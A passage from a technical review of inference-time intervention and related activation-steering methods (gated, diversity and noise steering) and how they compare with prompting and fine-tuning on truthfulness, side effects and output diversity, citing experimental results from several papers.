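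When applied to those same layers, Linear-AcT left 0.90% of continuations toxic and ITI left 0.74%, a difference within the variation between runs. But Linear-AcT raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.23, while ITI raised it by 0.92. Someone who already uses ITI could therefore try a linear map in the same place before moving the edit elsewhere.

### Gates that edit only some tokens

ITI shifts an activation even when it already looks like the wanted kind. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced a method called MAT-STEER that reduces this overcorrection with a gate. The gate is a small classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token's activation $a$, and this number multiplies the steering vector θ:

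$$a' = a + \mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot a+c)\;\theta$$

The weights $w$, the constant $c$ and the vector θ are all learned in training. The objective favours edits that make unwanted activations match the distribution of wanted ones. It also penalises the gate for opening on wanted activations, and for opening more than necessary on unwanted ones. If there are several targets, such as truthfulness and low bias, each has its own gate and vector, and training keeps the vectors nearly perpendicular so that they interfere less. A last step rescales the edited activation to its original length.

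MAT-STEER edits the attention output of one layer, and only at the question's tokens, so it doesn't repeat the shift at every token of the answer. The edit can still influence the answer, because the answer's tokens attend to the question's.

On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-STEER scored 61.9% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, compared with 52.7% for ITI and 49.9% for the unsteered model. GPT-4 rated MAT-STEER's free-form answers above ITI's in 72% of comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gain to picking the right tokens to shift, and they report that shifting all tokens gave 58.1% and shifting random ones gave 54.4%. The size of that advantage is uncertain because their table gives all these figures for Llama, but its scores for the unsteered model match those they report elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, so the comparison may mix two models.

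They did not measure output diversity, and a gate could increase or decrease it. Suppose a wanted activation is at 1, an unwanted one is at 0, and the full shift is 1. ITI moves them to 2 and 1, so they are still 1 apart. A perfect gate shifts only the unwanted activation, so both end up at 1 and the difference disappears. Answers that were already good keep their variety, but the activations behind the others move into the same region. Training on whole distributions limits this loss of variety by discouraging the edited activations from bunching at a single point. Finding out which effect is larger requires measuring the diversity of sampled answers.

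### Different vectors for parallel samples

A model can generate several answers to one prompt in parallel, each with its own steering vector. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method of this kind called SPREAD. It chooses vectors that push the samples' activations as far apart as possible, without steering them toward a particular behaviour.

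The measure of distance is volume. For two samples, it is the area of the parallelogram that their activations span. If both activations are (3, 0), the area is 0, and adding any common shift leaves it at 0. Adding (0, 1) to one and (0, −1) to the other gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with an area of 6. For $N$ samples, let the columns of $H$ be the activations and the columns of $V$ the steering vectors $v_i$. SPREAD looks for the vectors that maximise

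$$\log\det\!\big(I+(H+V)^\top(H+V)\big)$$

where each $v_i$ has a fixed length. The identity matrix $I$ makes the score count the volumes of all subsets of samples, so one outlier can't compensate for a cluster of near-copies.

Khanh and colleagues applied the vectors in the last layer of two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and recomputed them at tokens 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600. They used GPT-4.1-mini to count the distinct approaches among the solutions to mathematics problems. On the 30 AIME problems, the base model's count at temperature 0.8 rose from 3.6 to 6.8. On the 500 problems of MATH500 it rose only from 2.97 to 3.03, and on OlympiadBench it fell slightly.

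The AIME gains also look doubtful. Without steering, the base model's counts at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 were 3.0, 6.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 6.7, but variety should rise fairly smoothly with temperature. Where the unsteered count was above 6, SPREAD added almost nothing. SPREAD's vectors may have been too short. Their length depends on a setting $C$, and even at the larger value tested, $C=10$, the shift is less than 1% of the length of any activation of length 100 or more.

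*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much stronger version, STARS, which recomputes the vectors at every token and requires them to be at right angles to one another and equally long. (Mathematicians call the set of all such groups of vectors a Stiefel manifold.) Solving for the vectors exactly would be too slow, so STARS starts from random directions at right angles to the current activations and takes one calculated step. This comes within about 2% of the full solution in 3% of the time.

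STARS adds its vectors to the outputs of attention heads, as ITI does, but to all the heads in one layer. At its stronger setting, with 20 nearly identical activations, each vector is about three times as long as the activation it changes.

Zhu and colleagues had small models write 20 test cases for each of a set of programs, then measured coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests ran. At temperature 1, STARS raised coverage on Qwen3-1.7B from 60% to 91%. Coverage with just one test per program also rose, from 57% to 82%, so most of the gain came from an increase in the share of tests that work at all, from 12% to 42%, and less from tests that reach different lines. On Gemma-1.1-2B, coverage rose from 5% to 35%, but the share of tests free of syntax errors fell from 90% to 80%.

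The second test is a cleaner measure of within-prompt diversity. Two 3-billion-parameter models wrote four scientific ideas for each of 118 keywords, and GPT-4.1-mini rated how different the four were:

| Model | Temperature | Ordinary sampling | STARS, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.2 | 2.68 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 | 5.42 | 5.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2 | 3.27 | 4.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0 | 5.41 | 5.60 |

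The scores are out of 10. STARS increased variety while ratings of originality and feasibility hardly changed. But ordinary sampling at temperature 1 produced more variety than STARS did at 0.2. Where the temperature can be raised to 1, that is a better first step than STARS, which then adds only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

Zhu and colleagues did not combine STARS with a behavioural target, but the two kinds of shift can be added together. Each sample's head output would become $z_i+s+v_i$, where $s$ is the common ITI shift and $v_i$ is the sample's own vector. If every $v_i$ is at right angles to ITI's steering direction θ, it doesn't change the shift along θ in that head. Later layers could still mix the effects of $s$ and $v_i$, so an experiment would have to check both the target behaviour and the variety of the answers.

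### Noise in the residual stream

Random noise is a simpler way to shift each sample differently, because it needs no coordination between samples. It also directly increases the spread of activations by adding its own variance. *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation* (Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan, 2026) tested this method on short Arabic stories for early reading tests. These stories have to be simple but not repetitive.

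They added normally distributed noise to the residual stream after selected layers, only while the model was writing. Its standard deviation at token $t$ was

$$\sigma(t)=0.175\,m\cdot\tfrac12\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

where $m$ is the typical size of the model's activations. The noise is strongest at the first token and disappears by token $T$. Early tokens tend to settle the characters and plot, so noise there can change the story, and the model can then finish it undisturbed.

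Each of five models wrote 50 stories from the same prompt at temperature 1, with and without noise. GPT-5.3 rated their quality out of 10:

| Model | Vendi score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 8B | 4.71 → 7.09 | 8.08 → 6.97 |
| ALLaM 7B | 7.14 → 8.42 | 7.23 → no lower |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.45 → 11.64 | 4.64 → 3.67 |
| AceGPT 8B | 9.95 → 10.23 | 5.78 → 5.11 |
| Fanar 9B | 8.47 → 8.61 | 7.97 → 8.33 |

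Diversity rose in all five models, though the gains for AceGPT and Fanar are small enough that they could be due to chance. Khalid and colleagues tested whether changes in quality and rule-breaking were statistically significant, but did not do so for the Vendi scores. Noise didn't turn any model's stories into gibberish, but raising the temperature to 1.8 ruined at least half of the stories from AceGPT and Phi-4-mini. The higher temperature also made ALLaM's and Fanar's stories harder to read by two or three school grades, while noise left their reading level unchanged.

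Combining noise with ITI requires care about where the noise is added. When Khalid and colleagues added similar noise to the output of the attention step, 28% of ALLaM's stories and 34% of Fanar's collapsed. Scaling the noise by how sharply the heads focused on a few tokens cut those rates to 0% and 2%. Noise confined to ITI's few dozen heads might have too little effect, since large random shifts in 48 heads barely affected LLaMA-7B. It is therefore safer to start by adding noise to the residual stream and leaving ITI's shift in the heads unchanged.

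## Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Engineers who want a more truthful or less toxic model can write instructions, add examples to the prompt or fine-tune the model instead of editing its activations. ITI is worth the extra work only if it gives better control, does less damage to other abilities, keeps answers more varied or needs less data. Most of the evidence on these points comes from separate experiments, many of which tested steering methods other than ITI.

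### The first comparison on LLaMA-7B

Li and colleagues gave prompting, fine-tuning and ITI the same 5% of TruthfulQA, about 41 questions. They chose this small share because the examples for few-shot prompting have to fit into the model's input. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained all of LLaMA-7B's weights to make the true reference answers more probable and the false ones less so. The results are averages over three runs:

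| Method | True\*informative | True | Informative | CE | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.5% | 31.6% | 97% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 77% | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 89% | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 100% | – | – |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | 96% | – | – |

The informative column is the combined score divided by the share of true answers. Fine-tuning and ITI made the model about equally truthful, but nearly a quarter of the fine-tuned model's answers were uninformative. Few-shot prompting matched ITI's truthfulness, and almost all of its answers were informative.

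Using the prompt and ITI together gave the best combined score, but the 1.9-point gain over the prompt alone may be due to chance, since ITI's score in a similar test varied by about 5 points between runs. If every uninformative answer counted as true, 49.5% of answers would be both true and informative with the prompt alone, and 49.6% with ITI added. Multiple-choice accuracy was 32.5% with or without ITI.

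The KL divergence makes fine-tuning look almost harmless, but the training method explains much of this. When the researchers trained only on questions and answers, CE and KL rose sharply. They therefore alternated this training with ordinary next-token prediction on Open Web Text, a collection of web pages. The model was in effect minimising two losses at once:

$$L \approx L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{web}}$$

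Here λ is the weight of the web text in the training mixture. When training on answers made the model worse at predicting web pages, training on the web text counteracted this. Li and colleagues then measured CE and KL on text from the same collection, which is why the fine-tuned model predicted it slightly better than the original did. The KL of 0.01 therefore reflects only how little the model's predictions on web text changed, and the informativeness of its answers to questions still fell by about 20 points.

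ITI has no such correction, so its KL of 0.40 is not directly comparable. The researchers reported no CE or KL for prompting. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and affects the model only while the prompt is present.

The small amount of data probably hurt fine-tuning more than ITI. ITI scored 42.3% with half of the questions instead of 5%, no better than before, although the test procedure also differed. LLaMA-7B is also a 2023 model that was not trained to follow instructions, so the comparison can't show how well a plain instruction would work on a current chat model.

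### Training the shift instead of computing it

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, kept the form of the ITI edit but trained its vectors. Their method first gives every head a vector of scaling factors, $A$, and trains these while all the model's own weights stay fixed:

$$z \leftarrow (1+A)\odot z$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each number in the head's output has its own factor. A penalty keeps most factors near zero, and the heads with the largest $A$ are the ones that training most needed to change. LoFiT then discards the factors and trains one offset, $v$, for each of these heads:

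$$z \leftarrow z+v$$

The result has the same form as an ITI edit, a constant vector added to the outputs of a few heads. In Llama 2-7B it changes 32 heads and contains only 4,096 trained parameters.

The researchers tested LoFiT on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and two reasoning tasks, using at most 326 training examples for each. MQuAKE asks questions that depend on a fact the prompt has altered, and CLUTRR asks how two members of a family are related. They also trained offsets for heads chosen at random or by ITI's probes, which separates the effect of the heads from that of the vectors. These are averages over the three tasks and three models (Gemma-7B and two sizes of Llama 2):

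| Heads | Vectors | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 38.5% |
| Chosen by ITI's probes | Computed by ITI | 47.6% |
| Random | Trained | 69.4% |
| Chosen by ITI's probes | Trained | 71.9% |
| Chosen by LoFiT | Trained | 73.4% |

LoFiT beat ITI by almost 26 points, and about 24 of those points came from training the offsets for the heads ITI had already chosen. Trained offsets in random heads also did far better than ITI. Adding a constant offset to a few heads can therefore change a model's answers a great deal, and ITI's main weakness in this test was how it computed the offset.

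Some of the gain may be superficial. The two reasoning tasks accept only an exact match, so training can help by teaching the model the expected answer format. For TruthfulQA, Yin and colleagues trained the offsets with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. The offsets could therefore learn the difference in style between true and false reference answers.

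ITI's vectors may also mix helpful and harmful changes. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) found that shifting one well-chosen number in a head's output can work better than shifting the whole head. Li and colleagues badly damaged LLaMA-7B by shifting single numbers, but they had chosen those numbers by probe weight, not by testing their effect.

LoFiT performed about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model's weights, while training 20 to 200 times fewer parameters. The tests measured accuracy, so they don't show which method keeps answers more varied.

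### What a prompt does inside an attention head

Prompting also works by changing activations. A head's output $z$ is a weighted average of one value vector per token. If someone adds a token with the value $v_p$ to the prompt and the head gives it a share $w$ of its attention, the other tokens share the remaining $1-w$. The new output is

$$z'=(1-w)\,z+w\,v_p = z+w\,(v_p-z)$$

ITI adds the same shift to every output of a head, but the shift from a prompt token depends on the output. Suppose the token's value vector $v_p$ is (1.5, 1.6) and its attention weight $w$ is 0.2. An output of (0.5, −0.4) becomes (0.7, 0), a shift of (0.2, 0.4), while (1.0, 0.2) becomes (1.1, 0.48), a shift of (0.1, 0.28). This brings the two outputs 20% closer together, whereas ITI would leave the distance between them unchanged. The calculation covers a single head in the first layer, where the prompt token has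 not yet changed the rest of the input. Later layers can increase or reduce the distance.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives conditions under which steering one existing token produces exactly the same head output as adding one prompt token. It also finds that steering briefly can compete with prompting. ITI applies its shift until the end of the answer, but this is not always necessary, because the edit can shape behaviour well after it stops.

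The share $w$ varies from token to token, so a prompt can strongly affect some parts of an answer and barely affect others. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this by running the same answer through a model with and without an instruction and subtracting the activations. With an instruction to be sycophantic, the difference in Llama-3.2-3B was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ITI adds the same shift at every token.

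They then trained a form of steering to imitate the prompt. It multiplies a fixed vector by a number that a small classifier computes from each token's activation, much like the gates in MAT-STEER.

### Control with and without a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering and prompting on three unwanted traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted the strength of each steering method until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then had a language model rate how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. All the methods edited the residual stream, not individual heads:

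| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference between averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained to vary by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Vectors computed as a difference between averages, as in ITI, worked much less well than the prompt. As with LoFiT, training made fixed vectors much more effective. The trained vectors did about as well as the version that varies by token when applied at every layer, so a constant shift can still give strong control. But the training examples came from answers that a prompt had already produced, so this method still requires a prompt that works.

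Steering can also add to what a prompt achieves. On a test of formatting instructions, outputs followed the rule in only 11% to 19% of cases with a trained fixed vector in one layer alone, similar to ITI's failures in *RealControlBench*. The prompt alone reached 62% to 86%, and the two together reached 74% to 92%, a gain of 6 to 16 percentage points for each of the four models. Coherence fell by 0.5 to 4.2 points out of 100.

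These results are better evidence for combining the two approaches than Li and colleagues' small gain on TruthfulQA. However, they do not test ITI, because the vector came from training and changed the whole residual stream at one layer.

### Side effects in a test of 23 methods

An edit can reach its target and still make a model worse at other things. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation suite called SteerScope to measure this. In October 2026 they published results for 23 methods on the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with prompting, LoRA and supervised fine-tuning as baselines.

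The task was to make a model's answers express a given concept, such as a topic, whatever the question. There were 500 concepts, each with 72 pairs of training answers that did and did not express it. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each new answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The suite also has eleven measures of side effects:

| Area | What the suite measures |
|---|---|
| Language | Fluency |
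| Abilities | Relevance to the instruction, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, obedience to formatting rules |
| Safety and reliability | Truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, social bias in ambiguous and in clear situations |

To combine them, Yang and colleagues divided each loss by the full range of its scale and took the average:

$$D=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{score before}_j-\text{score after}_j}{\text{range}_j}$$

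The sign of $D$ is reversed for measures where a lower score is better, so a positive $D$ always means that the model got worse. A value of 0.10 is an average loss of 10% of the scale.

On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects. The strongest version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which edits all layers, raised the concept score on Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points, but with a $D$ of 0.12. Steering could therefore go further than the prompt, at a price. A separate test on 50 concepts gives more detail for Gemma-2-2B:

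| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Effect kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

All three scores run from 0 to 2. The figures for supervised fine-tuning cover only 13 concepts because of its cost. LoRA and fine-tuning expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt did, but their answers strayed further from the question. The difference between averages achieved a third of the prompt's gain and did more damage. The last column compares the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish to the score in English.

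The main result does not depend much on weighting all eleven side effects equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights for each model. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. With weights concentrated on a few measures, this was true of 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

The choice of measures matters more. On AxBench, an older benchmark that scores only concept, relevance and fluency, Heyman and Vandeputte's method beat prompting by 0.871 to 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and by 1.120 to 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. That advantage no longer looks clear when the scoring also includes the wider set of side effects.

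Yang and colleagues list ITI in an appendix that catalogues steering methods, but it was not among the 23 methods they tested. The most similar methods they tested took a steering direction from either the difference between averages or the weights of a linear probe, and added it to the residual stream at layer 20. The results therefore count against the usual ways of computing a steering direction, but they can't show whether editing a few attention heads would do less harm.

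The task also favours prompting, because a model can follow an instruction to mention a topic more easily than an instruction to know the truth. None of the eleven measures covers output diversity, so a method could give nearly the same fluent, relevant answer every time without losing points.

### Steering one behaviour moves others

Side effects also include changes in behaviour that no ability test would detect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (August 2026) tracked 67 behaviours, from conciseness to the detection of harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a vector for each behaviour from the difference between average activations and added it to the residual stream at one layer. In each model, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

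For each of these vectors, the researchers generated 20 answers to each of 96 prompts, at five strengths. Another model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. A typical vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, whereas random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. The side effects must therefore depend on the vector's direction, not just on the disturbance it causes.

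Many of the side effects follow one pattern, which accounts for about 64% of the variation. Behaviours such as initiative and detailed explanation rise together while conciseness falls, or the reverse. An edit aimed at something else may therefore change how much the model elaborates, which can affect diversity tests because longer answers look less varied on many lexical measures. But answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so correcting for it would not remove most of them.

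In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. An engineer therefore can't predict side effects only from how closely two vectors' directions match, because that similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

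Ong and colleagues propose a better forecast that needs no steered text:

$$\hat M_{ij}=\langle W v_i,\ r_j\rangle$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for the behaviour being steered, and $r_j$ is a probe that detects another behaviour a few layers later. The matrix $W$, learned from ordinary answers, estimates how a change at the earlier layer appears at the later one. Among the 10% of effects it ranked as strongest, the forecast correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58% of cases.

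The same forecast could work for ITI, since each edited head also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, but editing heads in several layers would make the forecast harder. The study did not compare steering with prompting or fine-tuning. An instruction to be thorough may well change many other behaviours.

### Fine-tuning can narrow answers more than any tested edit

The ITI variant's loss of diversity is small compared with the losses from ordinary post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Karouzos and colleagues measured within-prompt diversity in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models, which means that 16 answers from a finished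 model had, on average, less variety than two completely different answers would.

The family includes a Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct model, which answers directly. The table shows how much of the base model's mean embedding distance each stage removed or restored:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
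| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Training data seems to matter as much as the training method. The supervised answers for Think came from only two other models, while those for Instruct came from a broader set of sources. Instruct regained some of the lost variety even though its training started from the Think model after its supervised stage. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity on average, so fine-tuning does not have to make answers much more alike.

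Some of the variety was lost because the models made fewer mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on short programming problems and 83% on formatting instructions. The trade-off between variety and quality was clearest in story writing, where the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

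On TruthfulQA, the Think model lost 79% of its diversity. The original ITI experiments provide no equivalent figure, and the Self-BLEU score that rose slightly for the ITI variant measured diversity across prompts on another task. These results therefore can't be used to rank the two methods. Post-training on millions of examples also changes a model much more than fine-tuning on 41 questions or training a few thousand offsets. Still, training may already have narrowed a chat model's answers before an engineer adds ITI.

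### Prompts can narrow answers or widen them

Even the format of a prompt affects how varied a model's answers are. Chat software usually wraps a user's message in a template, markers that show where the message begins and whose turn comes next. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same requests with and without this template, at temperature 1. On six of the nine tasks they compared ten answers to the same prompt, and on the other three they pooled 1,024 answers to a single request. Both designs measure within-prompt diversity.

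Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, Llama-3-8B's mean embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When asked to invent a news headline, one model wrote overwhelmingly about science with the template but covered sport, health and politics without it.

Diversity remained low when Yun and colleagues replaced the special markers with meaningless ones, so the effect did not come only from the special markers. Plain labels for the user and assistant raised diversity only a little. The template made the model's next-token probabilities more concentrated early in the answer, and higher temperatures did not undo the loss of diversity.

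Removing the template makes models worse at mathematics and formatting tasks, which they do better when the prompt looks like their training data. It can also change the activations that an ITI edit was built on, so combining it with ITI calls for rebuilding the directions and tuning α again.

Rewording the prompt is a less invasive option. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each, using a plain request and five reworded versions. One version asked for a creative metaphor, another told the model to avoid what most language models would write, and a third told it to write as a poet known for startling imagery.

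All five rewordings raised diversity on most measures. The poet prompt had the largest effect, even though it produced the shortest answers. Within a single model, it raised the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions over which the answers spread, from 17.4 to 28.9. Effective rank is computed from eigenvalues in the same way as the Vendi score. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

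It is less certain that the models had more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this could be chance, and the labelling model failed to classify about twice as many answers as before. The researchers also did not establish whether the metaphors were as good. Still, rewording the prompt takes so little effort that it makes sense to try it before steering for variety.

### Data, access and cost

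The methods also differ in what an engineer must have before starting:

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | None for an instruction, a few dozen for a long few-shot prompt | Hundreds for LoFiT, millions for full post-training | As few as 40 with labels |
| Access to the model | Text input and output | Weights, or a provider's training service | Weights and activations |
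| Extra cost per answer | Processing a longer input | Almost none | Almost none if stored as a bias |
| Changing the strength | Rewrite the prompt | Usually train again | Change α |

One advantage of ITI over training is that it needs little data. In SteerScope, the difference between averages kept much of its full effect with a few examples per concept, while LoRA and several trained forms of steering needed more. But the full effect was small, so an engineer with more examples will often do better by training on them.

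ITI's greatest practical limit is that it requires access to the model's activations. A company that uses a model through a provider's website or programming interface usually can't read or change them, but it can always write a prompt. But users can sometimes override a prompt's instructions with text of their own. They can't remove an ITI vector that way, though their text may still outweigh its effect.

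### When each method is the better choice

Prompting is the best method to try first when someone can describe the behaviour they want and the model follows instructions well. It doesn't require access to the model's weights, and it did better than ITI in the original comparison. In SteerScope, it caused fewer side effects than stronger forms of steering. Prompting is also a good choice for producing synthetic data. In the detector experiment by Deshpande and colleagues, steered answers made better training data than prompted ones in only 30% of settings.

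Fine-tuning suits a behaviour that is hard to describe but easy to show in hundreds of good examples, especially if every answer should have it. The examples need to be varied and come from more than one source, and mixing in general text protects the model's other abilities. LoFiT is a sensible compromise when the weights are available but data is limited. It keeps ITI's small edit but trains the vectors instead of computing them.

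ITI makes most sense when an engineer has the weights and a few dozen labelled examples, and needs to adjust the strength of a behaviour without retraining for each level. A medical assistant might need a more cautious setting than a trivia game, and adjusting α can provide both from the same model. ITI is also better suited to behaviours that head edits have been able to change. The evidence is better for truthfulness on weaker models and for Llama's tendency to abandon correct answers than for strict formatting rules.

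Combining ITI with a prompt is worth testing when the prompt alone almost reaches the target. The comparison needs four conditions (neither method, each alone, and both together) with the same template and several sampled answers per question. If the combination improves the target score only by adding refusals or repeating one safe answer, the prompt alone is the better choice.

If the main aim is variety, a less heavily post-trained model, a reworded prompt or a higher temperature is a better starting point than ITI because it is more direct. If the answers must also be more truthful or less toxic, a weak ITI edit can be added afterwards, with α kept below the point where measured diversity begins to fall.
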